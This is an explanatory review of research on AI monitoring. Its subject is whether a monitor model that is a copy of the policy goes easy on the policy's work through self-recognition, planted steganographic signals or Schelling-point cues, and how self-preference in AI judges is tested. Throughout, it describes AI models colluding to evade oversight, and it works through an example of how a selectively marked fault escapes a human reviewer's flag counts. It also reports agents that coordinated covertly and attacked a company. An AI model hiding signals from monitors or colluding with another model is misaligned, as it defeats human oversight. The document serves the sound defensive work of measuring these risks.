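# Self-recognition and planted signals between AI models: which is harder to detect and which is harder to remove

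## Two reasons a model might go easy on its own model's work

In AI monitoring, one AI model reads another model's work and reports anything suspicious to a person. Researchers call the model that does the work the policy and the model that reads it the monitor. A monitor that compares or grades answers is usually called a judge. The policy might write code, answer customers or run experiments, and it produces far more than anyone has time to read. The person in charge therefore looks at what the monitor flags and accepts most of the rest without checking it. If the monitor doesn't flag a bad piece of work, it will probably go through.

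Companies already rely on such systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in June that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

Developers have an obvious motive for giving both jobs to the same model, since the newest model may be the only one able to follow what the newest model is doing. Two copies of a model run on identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. They need not have any memory in common. The monitor opens the policy's text cold, in a conversation of its own. Even so, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, warn that a model may recognise the output of another copy of itself and then judge it with bias, or collude outright. Collusion in this setting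 means that the monitor passes work it should have flagged, because of something it shares with the policy. (A monitor that never spots the fault has failed too, but it has not gone easy on anyone.)

A monitor may go easy on its own model's work because it notices that the text reads like its own, even though nobody intended it to, or because the policy deliberately put something in the text for it to find. Testing each model alone may not reveal either problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system when they interact.

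### Three kinds of cue

In passive self-recognition, a model distinguishes text written by the same model from other text, even though the writer did nothing to make it recognisable. Similarly, a person might recognise a colleague's handwriting on an unsigned note, even though the colleague wasn't trying to be recognised.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of language models' cognitive capabilities, describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution", meaning that the model recognizes its writing from regularities in the text and does not recall having written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises another possible mechanism, in which a model checks a text against traces of its earlier intentions in its internal activations. A monitor in a separate conversation never formed those intentions, so it can use only the text.

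A model's own text may differ from other text partly in how predictable the model finds it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models' output has lower entropy when they read their own text than when they read another model's, meaning that they spread probability less widely over the possible next words. The effect survived when the experimenters told every model, writer and reader alike, to adopt the persona of a pirate or a scientist. The difference therefore doesn't depend only on the default assistant's style, and the writer produces it without trying. Whether models can use this difference to identify who wrote a text is disputed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reported systematic failure across ten models, while St. Amand and colleagues found that results depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question.

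A planted signal is a feature that the policy deliberately puts in its output for the monitor to notice. If the signal is also meant to escape the human's notice, it is steganography, the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking content.

Some planted signals, called shared-key marks, depend on a secret or convention that the writer and reader agreed on beforehand. They work like a code word. A couple at a dinner party might agree that whoever mentions an early start tomorrow wants to go home, and the other guests hear an ordinary remark. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe two AI agents with undetectable backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has built into them. The agents deceive a human by exchanging concealed messages on a shared message board, while an overseer watches the board and sees nothing wrong. The human is worse off in the monitoring arrangement, because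 the overseer may itself be one of the two parties.

A focal-point cue works without prior agreement because each model expects the other to find the same choice obvious. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his argument that people often solve coordination problems by picking whatever stands out. Two people who lose each other in a strange city, without phones, may both head for the main railway station. Copies of one model should be good at this, since the same training gave them the same sense of what stands out. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) found that isolated copies of several models could signal to each other this way, though less well when sender and receiver came from different model families.

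| | Passive self-recognition | Shared-key mark | Focal-point cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday counterpart | A colleague's handwriting | An agreed code word | Two people choosing the same meeting place |
| Does the writer intend it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the text differ without it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What must writer and reader share? | Similar habits of writing | A secret or convention, settled beforehand | A similar sense of what is obvious |

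In borderline cases, a phrase counts as a planted signal if the policy chose it for the monitor to notice, and as handwriting if the policy uses it out of habit. Someone who has only the text may be unable to tell which it is.

The row about whether the text would differ also needs a qualification. A policy that plants a signal picks words it might not otherwise have picked, but those words can still be perfectly typical of it. In steganography, the cover distribution is the distribution of texts the policy would write if it were hiding nothing, and a careful enough writer can stay within it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues accordingly warn that agents can hide coordination in their messages so that nobody can distinguish it from harmless interaction, even by reading every message.

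Copies of one model already share much of what they need to signal to each other. They have the same habits, find the same choices obvious, and share any conventions learned in training. Replacing the monitor with an unrelated model removes much of this common ground, though any two models could in principle share a secret if they had some chance to acquire it. A focal-point cue is also easier for an investigator to decode than a shared-key mark, because it doesn't depend on a secret. If one copy can work out what the cue means, an investigator using a third copy has a fair chance of working it out too.

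*When can we trust untrusted monitoring?* (Gardner-Challis, Morgan S and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety arguments for AI monitors, makes the same distinctions between passive self-recognition, pre-shared signals and signals that rely on Schelling points.

AI models can also work together without a hidden cue. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they coordinated through openly written messages in a terse but readable shorthand, which is neither self-recognition nor a planted signal.

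### From noticing to leniency

A cue in the text does harm only if the monitor notices it and gives a different verdict because of it. A model may well notice the cue without changing its verdict, just as a teacher who recognises a pupil's handwriting can still mark the essay fairly. *Know Thyself?* even treats self-recognition as desirable, on the ground that a model cannot be accountable for output it does not recognise as its own.

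Experimenters therefore have to measure separately whether a model recognises its own text and whether it judges that text leniently. St. Amand and colleagues ask a model in one set of prompts which text it wrote and in another which text is better. They found that the two answers tend to go together. Recognising a text can lead a model to favour it, but models also often claim a text because they think it is good, a habit known as the quality heuristic. A model that rates a text highly and claims it as its own may not have recognised it at all.

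The two threats also seem to differ in how noticing leads to action. Leniency after self-recognition can be a plain bias, like the one people have towards their own prose, and a monitor that is trying to be honest could have this bias without detecting it. A planted signal requires more of both models. The policy has to deliberately hide something and predict how the monitor will read the text. The monitor has to find the signal, understand what it stands for, and help the policy against the human. An honest monitor that noticed a strange mark could report it.

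### What each cue can convey

Even if self-recognition works perfectly and the monitor favours its own model's text, recognising a text shows only that its own model wrote it, which is true of the policy's good and bad work alike. If the policy wrote every text the monitor reviews, recognition doesn't help the monitor find the ones that need protecting.

A planted signal can single out a particular output. Identifying 10 specific outputs among 1,000 takes about 78 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 10 things from 1,000. Marking only those 10 provides all 78 bits, whereas self-recognition provides none if all 1,000 outputs have the same author.

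An invented example shows why this matters to the human reviewer. A policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. The monitor gives each output a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags everything above 50. A fair monitor scores the faulty outputs at 70. It scores most sound outputs around 20, but mistakenly scores 30 of them between 50 and 65. The reviewer reads the 40 flagged outputs and finds all 10 faulty ones.

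If the monitor is lenient towards everything it recognises and takes 25 points off every score, the faulty outputs drop to 45 and pass. The 30 false alarms also disappear, so the human, who is used to about 40 flags, gets none and would easily notice. The human can also fix this easily by lowering the threshold from 50 to 25, which flags the same 40 outputs again because the order of the scores has not changed.

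With a planted signal, the monitor scores 990 outputs exactly as a fair monitor would and gives the 10 marked ones a 20. The human gets 30 flags, all false alarms. The average score moves by half a point, compared with 25 points under uniform leniency. Changing the threshold doesn't help much, because the faulty outputs' scores now fall in the middle of the sound ones' scores, and the human would have to read about half the pile to catch them. Checks on the average score or the total number of flags will therefore tend to catch uniform leniency long before they catch a selective signal.

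The selective signal has its own weakness, because the policy can mark only the faults it detects. If it introduces a bug by accident, the output goes unmarked and the monitor judges it normally. A uniformly lenient monitor is equally easy on accidental bugs and deliberate sabotage. For a developer worried mainly about ordinary bad code, that bias may be a bigger problem than planted signals, which matter most where the policy might be working against its developer.

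Real leniency would vary more than a flat 25 points off everything. St. Amand and colleagues found that recognition accuracy differs between coding, summarising and other tasks, so a monitor might go easier on summaries than on code. The quality heuristic could even help the human. If the monitor attributes good-looking outputs to itself and bad-looking ones to other sources, a visibly faulty output gets less protection than a sound one. But a fault that the policy has hidden well would still be protected, because the output looks good. This unevenness doesn't single out 10 chosen outputs, but a tester should not expect passive leniency to show up as one constant shift.

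### When recognition becomes selective

So far we have assumed that the policy wrote every text the monitor reads. If the monitor also reads texts by other writers, "this is mine" is true of only some of them, and any leniency that follows recognition applies only to the texts the monitor recognizes as its own model's.

How much that conceals depends on where the faults are. Suppose a different model wrote 900 of the same 1,000 outputs and the policy wrote only 100, including all 10 faulty ones. The monitor takes 25 points off whatever it recognises as its own model's work, so the 10 faulty outputs drop to 45 and pass, while the other writer's 900 keep their scores. If 27 of the 30 false alarms belong to that writer, the human gets 27 flags and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch the 10 faulty outputs, but it would also flag every output by the other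 writer that scored between 25 and 50, and there could be hundreds. Recognition alone has hidden the same 10 faults that the planted signal hid. It has also lowered the scores of the policy's 90 sound outputs, which a planted signal would have left unchanged.

Even if faults are equally common in everyone's work, recognition still causes another kind of harm. The human sees the other writer's mistakes but misses the policy's, and may conclude that the policy is more reliable.

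Mixtures of this sort are common. An AI judge reads one whenever it ranks its own model's answers against those of competitors, so self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own model's answer, is a worry for public leaderboards that rely on AI judges. Some safety measures also create mixtures deliberately. In trusted editing, a weaker model that the developer trusts rewrites parts of a stronger model's output. In honeypotting, the developer shows the stronger model invented material to see whether it will misbehave. St. Amand and colleagues point out that a model could detect both measures if it can tell its own text from inserted text. It might not even need to recognise its own style, since the inserted text usually comes from a weaker model and the difference in quality could be enough.

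## Testing whether a model recognises its own text

Asking a model once whether it wrote a text gives little evidence of whether it can recognise its own writing, because some models almost always answer yes and others almost always answer no. A recognition test has to establish whether the answer depends on the author, so it needs texts by several authors and must rule out other influences on the answer.

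### Setting up the test

The tester first gives the same prompts to the model under test and to several other models, because if the prompts differed, the topic alone could reveal which model wrote a text. The most extensive measurements so far are in an August 2026 paper by St. Amand and colleagues, who used 250 prompts from four public datasets: 50 how-to articles to summarise, 100 open-ended chat requests, 50 questions on sensitive subjects and 50 programming problems. The prompts should resemble the policy's real work, because a model that recognises its own summaries may not recognise its own code.

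Models sometimes give away their authorship by naming themselves or their developer in an answer, so Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) filtered out every answer that did so in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They also ran versions of the test with a word limit for every model, since a model that habitually writes longer answers is easy to identify by length.

Hidden clues to a text's origin are harder to catch. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models notice when someone has inserted or altered their earlier messages. Their testing software had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answers, and the results changed substantially once the team removed them. Testers should therefore read the raw input the model receives, because the on-screen version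 may omit such tags.

The tester then decides whether to show one text at a time or two. With one, the tester asks "Is this yours?" after telling the model that half the texts are its own. With two, the model has to pick out its own. Pairs give the model more information because it can compare the two answers, but they also make it obvious which answer is better. Testers should use single texts for a monitor that reads outputs one by one and pairs for a judge that ranks answers.

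Where the text appears in the conversation also matters. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's, the assistant's (the model's own) or the system's. The tester can paste the texts into a user message, which is roughly how a monitor would receive the policy's work, or present them as the model's own earlier turns, which is how a model might receive its own replies after trusted editing.

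A model can claim to have written a message because of the turn label alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical messages into the assistant, user and system turns of 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3.8-27B attributed a message to itself with probability 0.77 in the assistant turn and at most 0.07 in the user or system turn. Seven of the 25 models recognised "their own" messages in this sense. Style can't explain the difference, because the words were the same each time. If a tester put the model's own texts in assistant turns and everyone else's in user turns, the model could get a perfect score by reading the labels, so all the texts in a comparison must go in the same type of turn.

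Tests also need to control for the order of the texts. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus tended to choose the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no order preference with two answers but favoured the last with three or five. These preferences were stronger with longer answers. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count both results. For single texts, St. Amand and colleagues had the model answer "1" or "2" and swapped the meanings of the digits halfway through, in case it simply preferred one digit.

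### Correcting for models that always say yes

Suppose a model claims 90% of its own texts and 80% of everyone else's. It is right about 90% of its own, but right about only 20% of the others, since those are the ones it correctly turns down. St. Amand and colleagues give the two groups equal weight, so the model scores (90 + 20) / 2 = 55%. The general formula for this balanced accuracy is

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of own texts claimed − share of others' texts claimed)

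A model that claims everything scores 50%, and so does one that claims nothing or flips a coin.

Without the correction, the score depends on the share of the texts that are the model's own. If only one in ten is, the model in the example gets 27% of its answers right, while a model that always answers "no" gets 90%.

Two models with the same balanced accuracy can behave differently, so a tester should report both claim rates as well. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of between 55% and 68%, depending on where the team had tampered with the conversation. It disowned only 9% to 35% of the inserted messages, but it never disowned a genuine one. The model in the example also scores 55%, but it disowns one in ten of its own texts, so a third of its "not me" answers are wrong.

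A small test can't reliably distinguish slight self-recognition from guessing. If a model is 55% accurate on 100 of its own texts and 100 by others, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. With 1,000 of each, the interval runs from about 53% to 57%, which is above the level expected from guessing.

### Recognising the style or picking the better answer

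Even with all these precautions, a model can pass the test just by picking the better answer, if it usually writes better answers than the models in the comparison.

St. Amand and colleagues measured how much of the apparent recognition comes from this habit. They tested 21 models from seven developers in 24 configurations, because three models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Thirteen of the models took all six versions of the test. In four versions, the model judged authorship from either a pair of texts or a single text, placed either in a user message or in the model's own earlier turns. The other two used nearly the same wording but had the model judge quality. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not cover this year's frontier systems.

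The team measured general quality by Elo scores from Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers from different models. On the usual Elo scale, voters prefer a model rated 100 points above another about 64% of the time.

Recognition accuracy varied with the Elo gap. Models scored almost perfectly when the other texts came from much weaker models, but below 50% when they came from stronger ones. A score below 50% means that the model could tell the texts apart but consistently chose the better answer as its own. The Elo gap accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation in each model's accuracy (an R² of 0.23 to 0.34), depending on the version of the test.

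The questions about quality gave more direct evidence of this. When the models compared pairs, how often a model chose its own answer as the better one accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it correctly claimed that answer. With single texts, the figure ranged from 4% to 75%. That drop is partly an artefact, because nearly all the single-text scores are close to 50%, which leaves little variation to explain.

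The team fitted a straight line to accuracy against the Elo gap and used its value at a gap of zero to estimate accuracy when quality is equal.

| Version of the test | Extra accuracy per 100 Elo points of advantage | Average accuracy at equal Elo | Configurations above 50% at equal Elo | Of these, 95% interval entirely above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, in a user message | 15 points | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
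| Single texts, in a user message | 6 points | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Pairs, as the model's own turns | 9 points | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Single texts, as the model's own turns | 5 points | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

One model has no Arena score, so the counts are 23 and 12 instead of 24 and 13. Individual models vary widely around the averages. For pairs in a user message, Qwen 3.0 80B scores 78% against an equally rated opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, Claude Opus 4.1 72%, GPT-4.1 53% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 44%.

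So most of these models recognise something beyond general quality, though it isn't certain that they recognise style. Elo measures how much people like a model's answers overall, and two models with the same score can differ a lot at summarising or coding. The team also did not control for the length or correctness of the answers. When it kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points, more capable models were barely better at recognition than less capable ones in the pairwise test (correlations of 0.03 to 0.27, down from 0.58 to 0.80). Some models still beat chance, but there were too few comparisons to be sure, and many compared models from the same developer, which may write alike for other reasons.

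A more direct check is to ask the model about both authorship and quality for the same pairs, then look at the pairs where it rates the other answer higher. A model that relies on quality alone will pick the other answer as its own there, so a model that still picks the answer it wrote must be using something else.

Results from one version of the test don't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.0 80B ranked first and third with pairs, but eighth and twelfth with single texts. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, doing well on single texts in all four kinds of task. Testing with pairs is therefore the wrong test for a model that will be deployed as a monitor reading one output at a time.

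### Why earlier studies disagreed

The earlier studies disagreed largely because they ran different tests. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own news summaries from human ones, whether it saw them in pairs or one at a time. But a model can do that by distinguishing machine text from human text, without being able to tell its own text from another model's. The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* has the same limitation because it also compares the model's text with human text.

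Davidson and colleagues compared models with other models and reached the opposite conclusion. They adapted the security questions that banks use to verify callers. They asked each of ten models to write questions whose answers should later help it identify itself. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

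Davidson and colleagues asked ten models to identify their own answers and concluded that there was no general self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, so both usually picked Claude's. Across all ten, the weaker models tended to pick the stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern barely changed when the models were asked which answer they preferred.

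On some individual questions, however, Davidson and colleagues found that a model picked out its own answer more than 90% of the time, usually because the answer opened with a stock phrase, refused the request or used unusual formatting. They think a series of such questions could let a model recognise itself with high accuracy. A model may therefore still recognise particular texts as its own even if its average accuracy across ordinary texts is low.

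*Know Thyself?*, from October 2025, set the hardest test. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered two questions about each: whether it had written the text, and which of the ten models had. The models named the correct author between 10% and 11% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author of a 500-word text, and five did so for the 100-word ones.

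The models were mostly guessing by reputation. Of all the answers about the longer texts, 97.7% named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of those texts. In their written reasoning, models associated good prose with these leading brands. GPT-5 once ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model that assumes it hasn't been released is unlikely to name itself, even if it can recognise its own style, so the naming question tests knowledge of the AI industry as much as recognition.

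The yes-or-no question avoids that problem, but its results are hard to interpret. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so always answering "no" would have scored 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, which the paper treats as failure. But a model that answered "yes" to 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others' would have an accuracy of only 80%, even though it could clearly recognise its own writing to some extent. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of its own texts a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. All ten models stayed below 30%. That rules out strong recognition but not weaker recognition. A model that claimed half of its own texts and 30% of the others' would have an F1 score of about 24%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on its own texts and on the others', would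 be 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Know Thyself?* therefore shows that none of the ten models it tested recognised its own text well. The models may still have had some ability to do so, and the result is compatible with the small advantage that St. Amand and colleagues later found with single texts.

### Recognition that the model does not report

All these tests rely on a model's answers when someone asks it who wrote a text. Its own text might also affect a model in ways that don't show in those answers. These effects could matter more in a monitor, since nobody normally asks a monitor who wrote the work.

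One such reaction shows up in the model's predictions. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a token and the sum runs over all of them. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely tokens give about 0.69 nats, and ten give about 2.3.

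Models have lower entropy when they read their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, published in May 2026, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts written by itself and four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. To check whether Llama's prose was simply more predictable, they repeated the measurement with every pairing of the five models. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's prose were the most predictable, the other four should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers too.

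The effect depends on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) did not show it. In models with about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the model's own text than on other models' text. This means that a model considers roughly 10% to 50% more candidates for the next token when it reads another model's text. The study covered only two or three models of each size, all well behind the frontier, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in current systems.

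The advantage also depends on training. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured four released versions of the open 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, taken from successive stages of its training. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, had essentially no advantage on its own writing. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the advantage appeared, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, extended the advantage to all positions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened it, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

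The first two of these training methods use prepared examples, so the model acquired the effect without practising on its own output. Nobody designed the training to produce the effect, and the paper does not fully explain why it appeared. Testers should therefore measure the version that will go into use, with the text in the position where the monitor will read it. A result from an earlier stage of training could overestimate or underestimate the effect.

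In the one case that Asvin G. and Lindsey examined closely, a model that said "I didn't write that" was not reporting this change in entropy. They asked Llama-3.1-70B open questions and supplied the beginning of its answers. For example, they asked about a food of its choice and forced the answer to begin with "Haggis is". When asked whether somebody had supplied the beginning, the model usually said yes. The experimenters then tried replacing its internal record of the question, before it gave its verdict, with the record of a question about haggis. This made the opening fit the question, and the probability that the model would report an insertion fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics to below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth.

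The model was evidently comparing the text with what it had planned to write in response to the question. To test whether surprise or entropy played any part, the experimenters split the replacement into two components, one along the internal directions that track surprise and entropy, and one containing everything else. The surprise and entropy component changed nothing by itself, and the other component reproduced the whole effect.

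Explicit recognition and the drop in entropy thus relied on different mechanisms, and a model could have one without the other. The evidence comes from a single model and from inserted openings rather than whole texts from another conversation. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a model's reported inability to recognise its own text as conclusive.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split in behaviour. They chose trivial questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted an earlier message in which it seemed to have chosen the other option. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its real preference while still claiming the inserted message as its own. Across all the models, spotting an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

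However, resistance is a doubtful sign of recognition, because a model may abandon an inserted opinion that conflicts with its own view even if it can't tell who wrote it. In further experiments, the style of the inserted text mainly affected whether a model called it foreign, while the content mainly affected whether the model returned to its own view.

### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to a model's weights can look for signs of recognition in its activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two. Each model then read its own summaries and the human-written ones while the experimenters recorded activations from a layer near its middle. They averaged the activations over each summary and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the model's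 summaries from the human ones.

The classifier correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of summaries, one model-written and one human-written, between 98.6% and 100% of the time, even without the source article. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, worked nearly as well when the article was available. Without the article, it did no better than chance for the three Llama models and ranked most pairs in the wrong order for the fourth model.

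That is weaker evidence of self-recognition than the paper's title suggests. All the comparison texts were human, so the classifier may have learned to detect machine writing in general. The experimenters also trained the classifier themselves on labelled examples, and a model's activations can contain enough information to separate two kinds of text without the model using that information. It would help to replace the human summaries with another model's, and to train the same classifier on the activations of an unrelated model reading the same texts. If the unrelated model's activations worked just as well, the signal would be in the text, and the model that wrote it would have no special access to that signal.

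The result of a self-recognition test can depend heavily on the comparison text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and human summaries with a probability near zero. But it was about equally confident in claiming summaries by its own base version, which had not gone through the later training that makes it a chat assistant. The model recognised text that it could have written, whether or not it was the author, so a test that compared its summaries only with human ones would have overstated its self-recognition.

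In the same paper, Llama wrote summaries under persona instructions such as "You are a pirate" and then judged them in its ordinary role as an assistant. It claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although it had written both. The results were asymmetric when Llama also judged in a persona. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

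Most companies give their models a system prompt that sets a role and a tone. If the policy and the monitor have different prompts in deployment, the test should use those prompts. A test that runs both models with their default settings could overstate how well the monitor will recognise the policy's work.

Low entropy can't serve as a recognition test by itself. Llama also had very low entropy when it read famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it readily denied writing them. A tester who uses entropy should compare texts that answer the same new prompts, and should check that the same texts aren't just as predictable to other models. Measuring entropy also requires the full set of next-token probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely provide, so an outside auditor may have to rely on asking the model questions.

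### What a pass or a fail allows an auditor to say

A pass shows only that the model distinguished its own text from that of the particular writers tested more often than chance would explain, on the kinds of task and with the text positions used. If those writers were all human, the result doesn't show that the model would recognise its text among other models' work. If the test used weaker models, the model may just have picked the better text, so a claim that it recognised its own style needs comparisons between texts of equal quality.

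Passing the test against weaker models is already a problem for trusted editing, because the inserted text usually comes from a weaker model. This is true whether the model relies on style or quality to tell the texts apart.

A monitor's claim rates for its own model's texts and for other texts are more informative than whether it passes the test. If it claims 90% of its own model's texts and 80% of everyone else's, any resulting leniency will be close to uniform. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the leniency would be selective and therefore much harder to correct.

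A fail supports even less than a pass. It shows only that the model did not show recognition when asked in this way, though the auditor can also estimate how large an effect the test might have missed. With 200 texts of each kind, for example, a balanced accuracy of 50% has a margin of about five points either way, so the test would probably have detected accuracy much further above chance than that. This limit applies only to the questions asked. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about a third of the insertions in its reasoning when asked the standard question, and 95% with the strongest prompting they tried. A tester should try several wordings before reporting a fail, and should let the model reason before it answers in at least one of them.

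A model can fail the test even if it can recognise its own text. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly every message from a set of coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones. Answering this way gives a balanced accuracy close to 50% whether or not the model can recognise its text, and a model hiding its ability could give the same answers. The auditor should report such a case as "no result" and examine entropy or activations if the weights are available.

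Neither a positive nor a negative result stays valid for long. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can teach a model to recognise its own text, so any further training is a reason to repeat the test.

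## Testing whether recognition makes a judge lenient

A judge that usually picks its own model's answer may be picking the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on problems with known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but those answers were often better. A tester therefore has to know which answer is correct before calling a verdict biased.

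### Counting only the cases where the judge was wrong

Self-preference is harmful when the judge chooses its own answer even though the other one is objectively better. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) measured it with QuALITY, a reading test that asks multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words.

Five models answered the test's 2,086 validation questions, each time picking one of four options and giving a short reason. Each model then judged pairs of answers, given the passage and the question. Mahbub and Feng showed every pair in both orders and discarded any verdict that changed with the order. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In the harmful cases, the judge's own answer was the wrong one, and they measured how often the judge chose it anyway.

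The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The larger ones were more accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped more sharply in the harmful cases. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout on the whole test, but less accurate than either Llama 4 model when its own answer was wrong. It picked itself as the winner in 73% of its comparisons, but won only 66% according to the answer key.

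That gap of seven points combines two kinds of error. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate them as follows:

overestimate = (share of pairs the judge loses × how often it picks its own answer there) − (share it wins × how often it rejects its own answer there)

Suppose a neutral judge has the same true win rate of 66% and gives the wrong verdict on one pair in five, whoever wrote the answers. It wrongly picks its own answer in 34% × 20% = 6.8% of pairs and wrongly rejects it in 66% × 20% = 13.2%. It would put its win rate at about 60%, so random error would have made DeepSeek-V3 look worse than it is. The two errors can also cancel out, so a judge with an accurate overall win rate may still wrongly prefer its own answer in many pairs. Counting only the harmful cases avoids this problem.

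### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

Even in the harmful cases, a wrong verdict need not be favouritism. The judge has already failed the question once, so it may find the question hard and be taken in by any plausible wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For each question that the judge got wrong, they found another model that had also got it wrong, and put that model's answer in place of the judge's. The measure of self-preference is then

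excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing the other model's wrong answer

with the same correct answer as the competitor both times. They applied this to the data and methods of four earlier studies, including those of Mahbub and Feng. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older method had measured was left, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

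The average hides large differences between judges. In the following selection, the third column is the second minus the fourth.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own wrong or inferior answer | Chooses another model's | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |
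| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

On QuALITY, the two small judges favored other models' mistakes over their own, and only Llama-4-Scout showed real self-preference. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng, who found harmful self-preference only in their three larger judges, though the control makes the effect much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 was not re-tested on QuALITY, so its seven-point overestimate has not been checked with this control. On the general knowledge questions, about a third of the large judges' apparent self-preference remained after the control, which is too much to ignore in a system that relies on one of these judges.

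The result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret because a summary is not simply right or wrong. Two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. The substitutes came from large models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better than its own summaries.

Open-ended work always raises this problem because it has no answer key. The usual substitute is a panel of outside judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to decide which answer was better, and measured how much more a judge favoured its own answers than the panel did. The panel isn't judging its own answers, but it may have other biases, such as a preference for a confident tone, so known answers are better evidence when the task has them.

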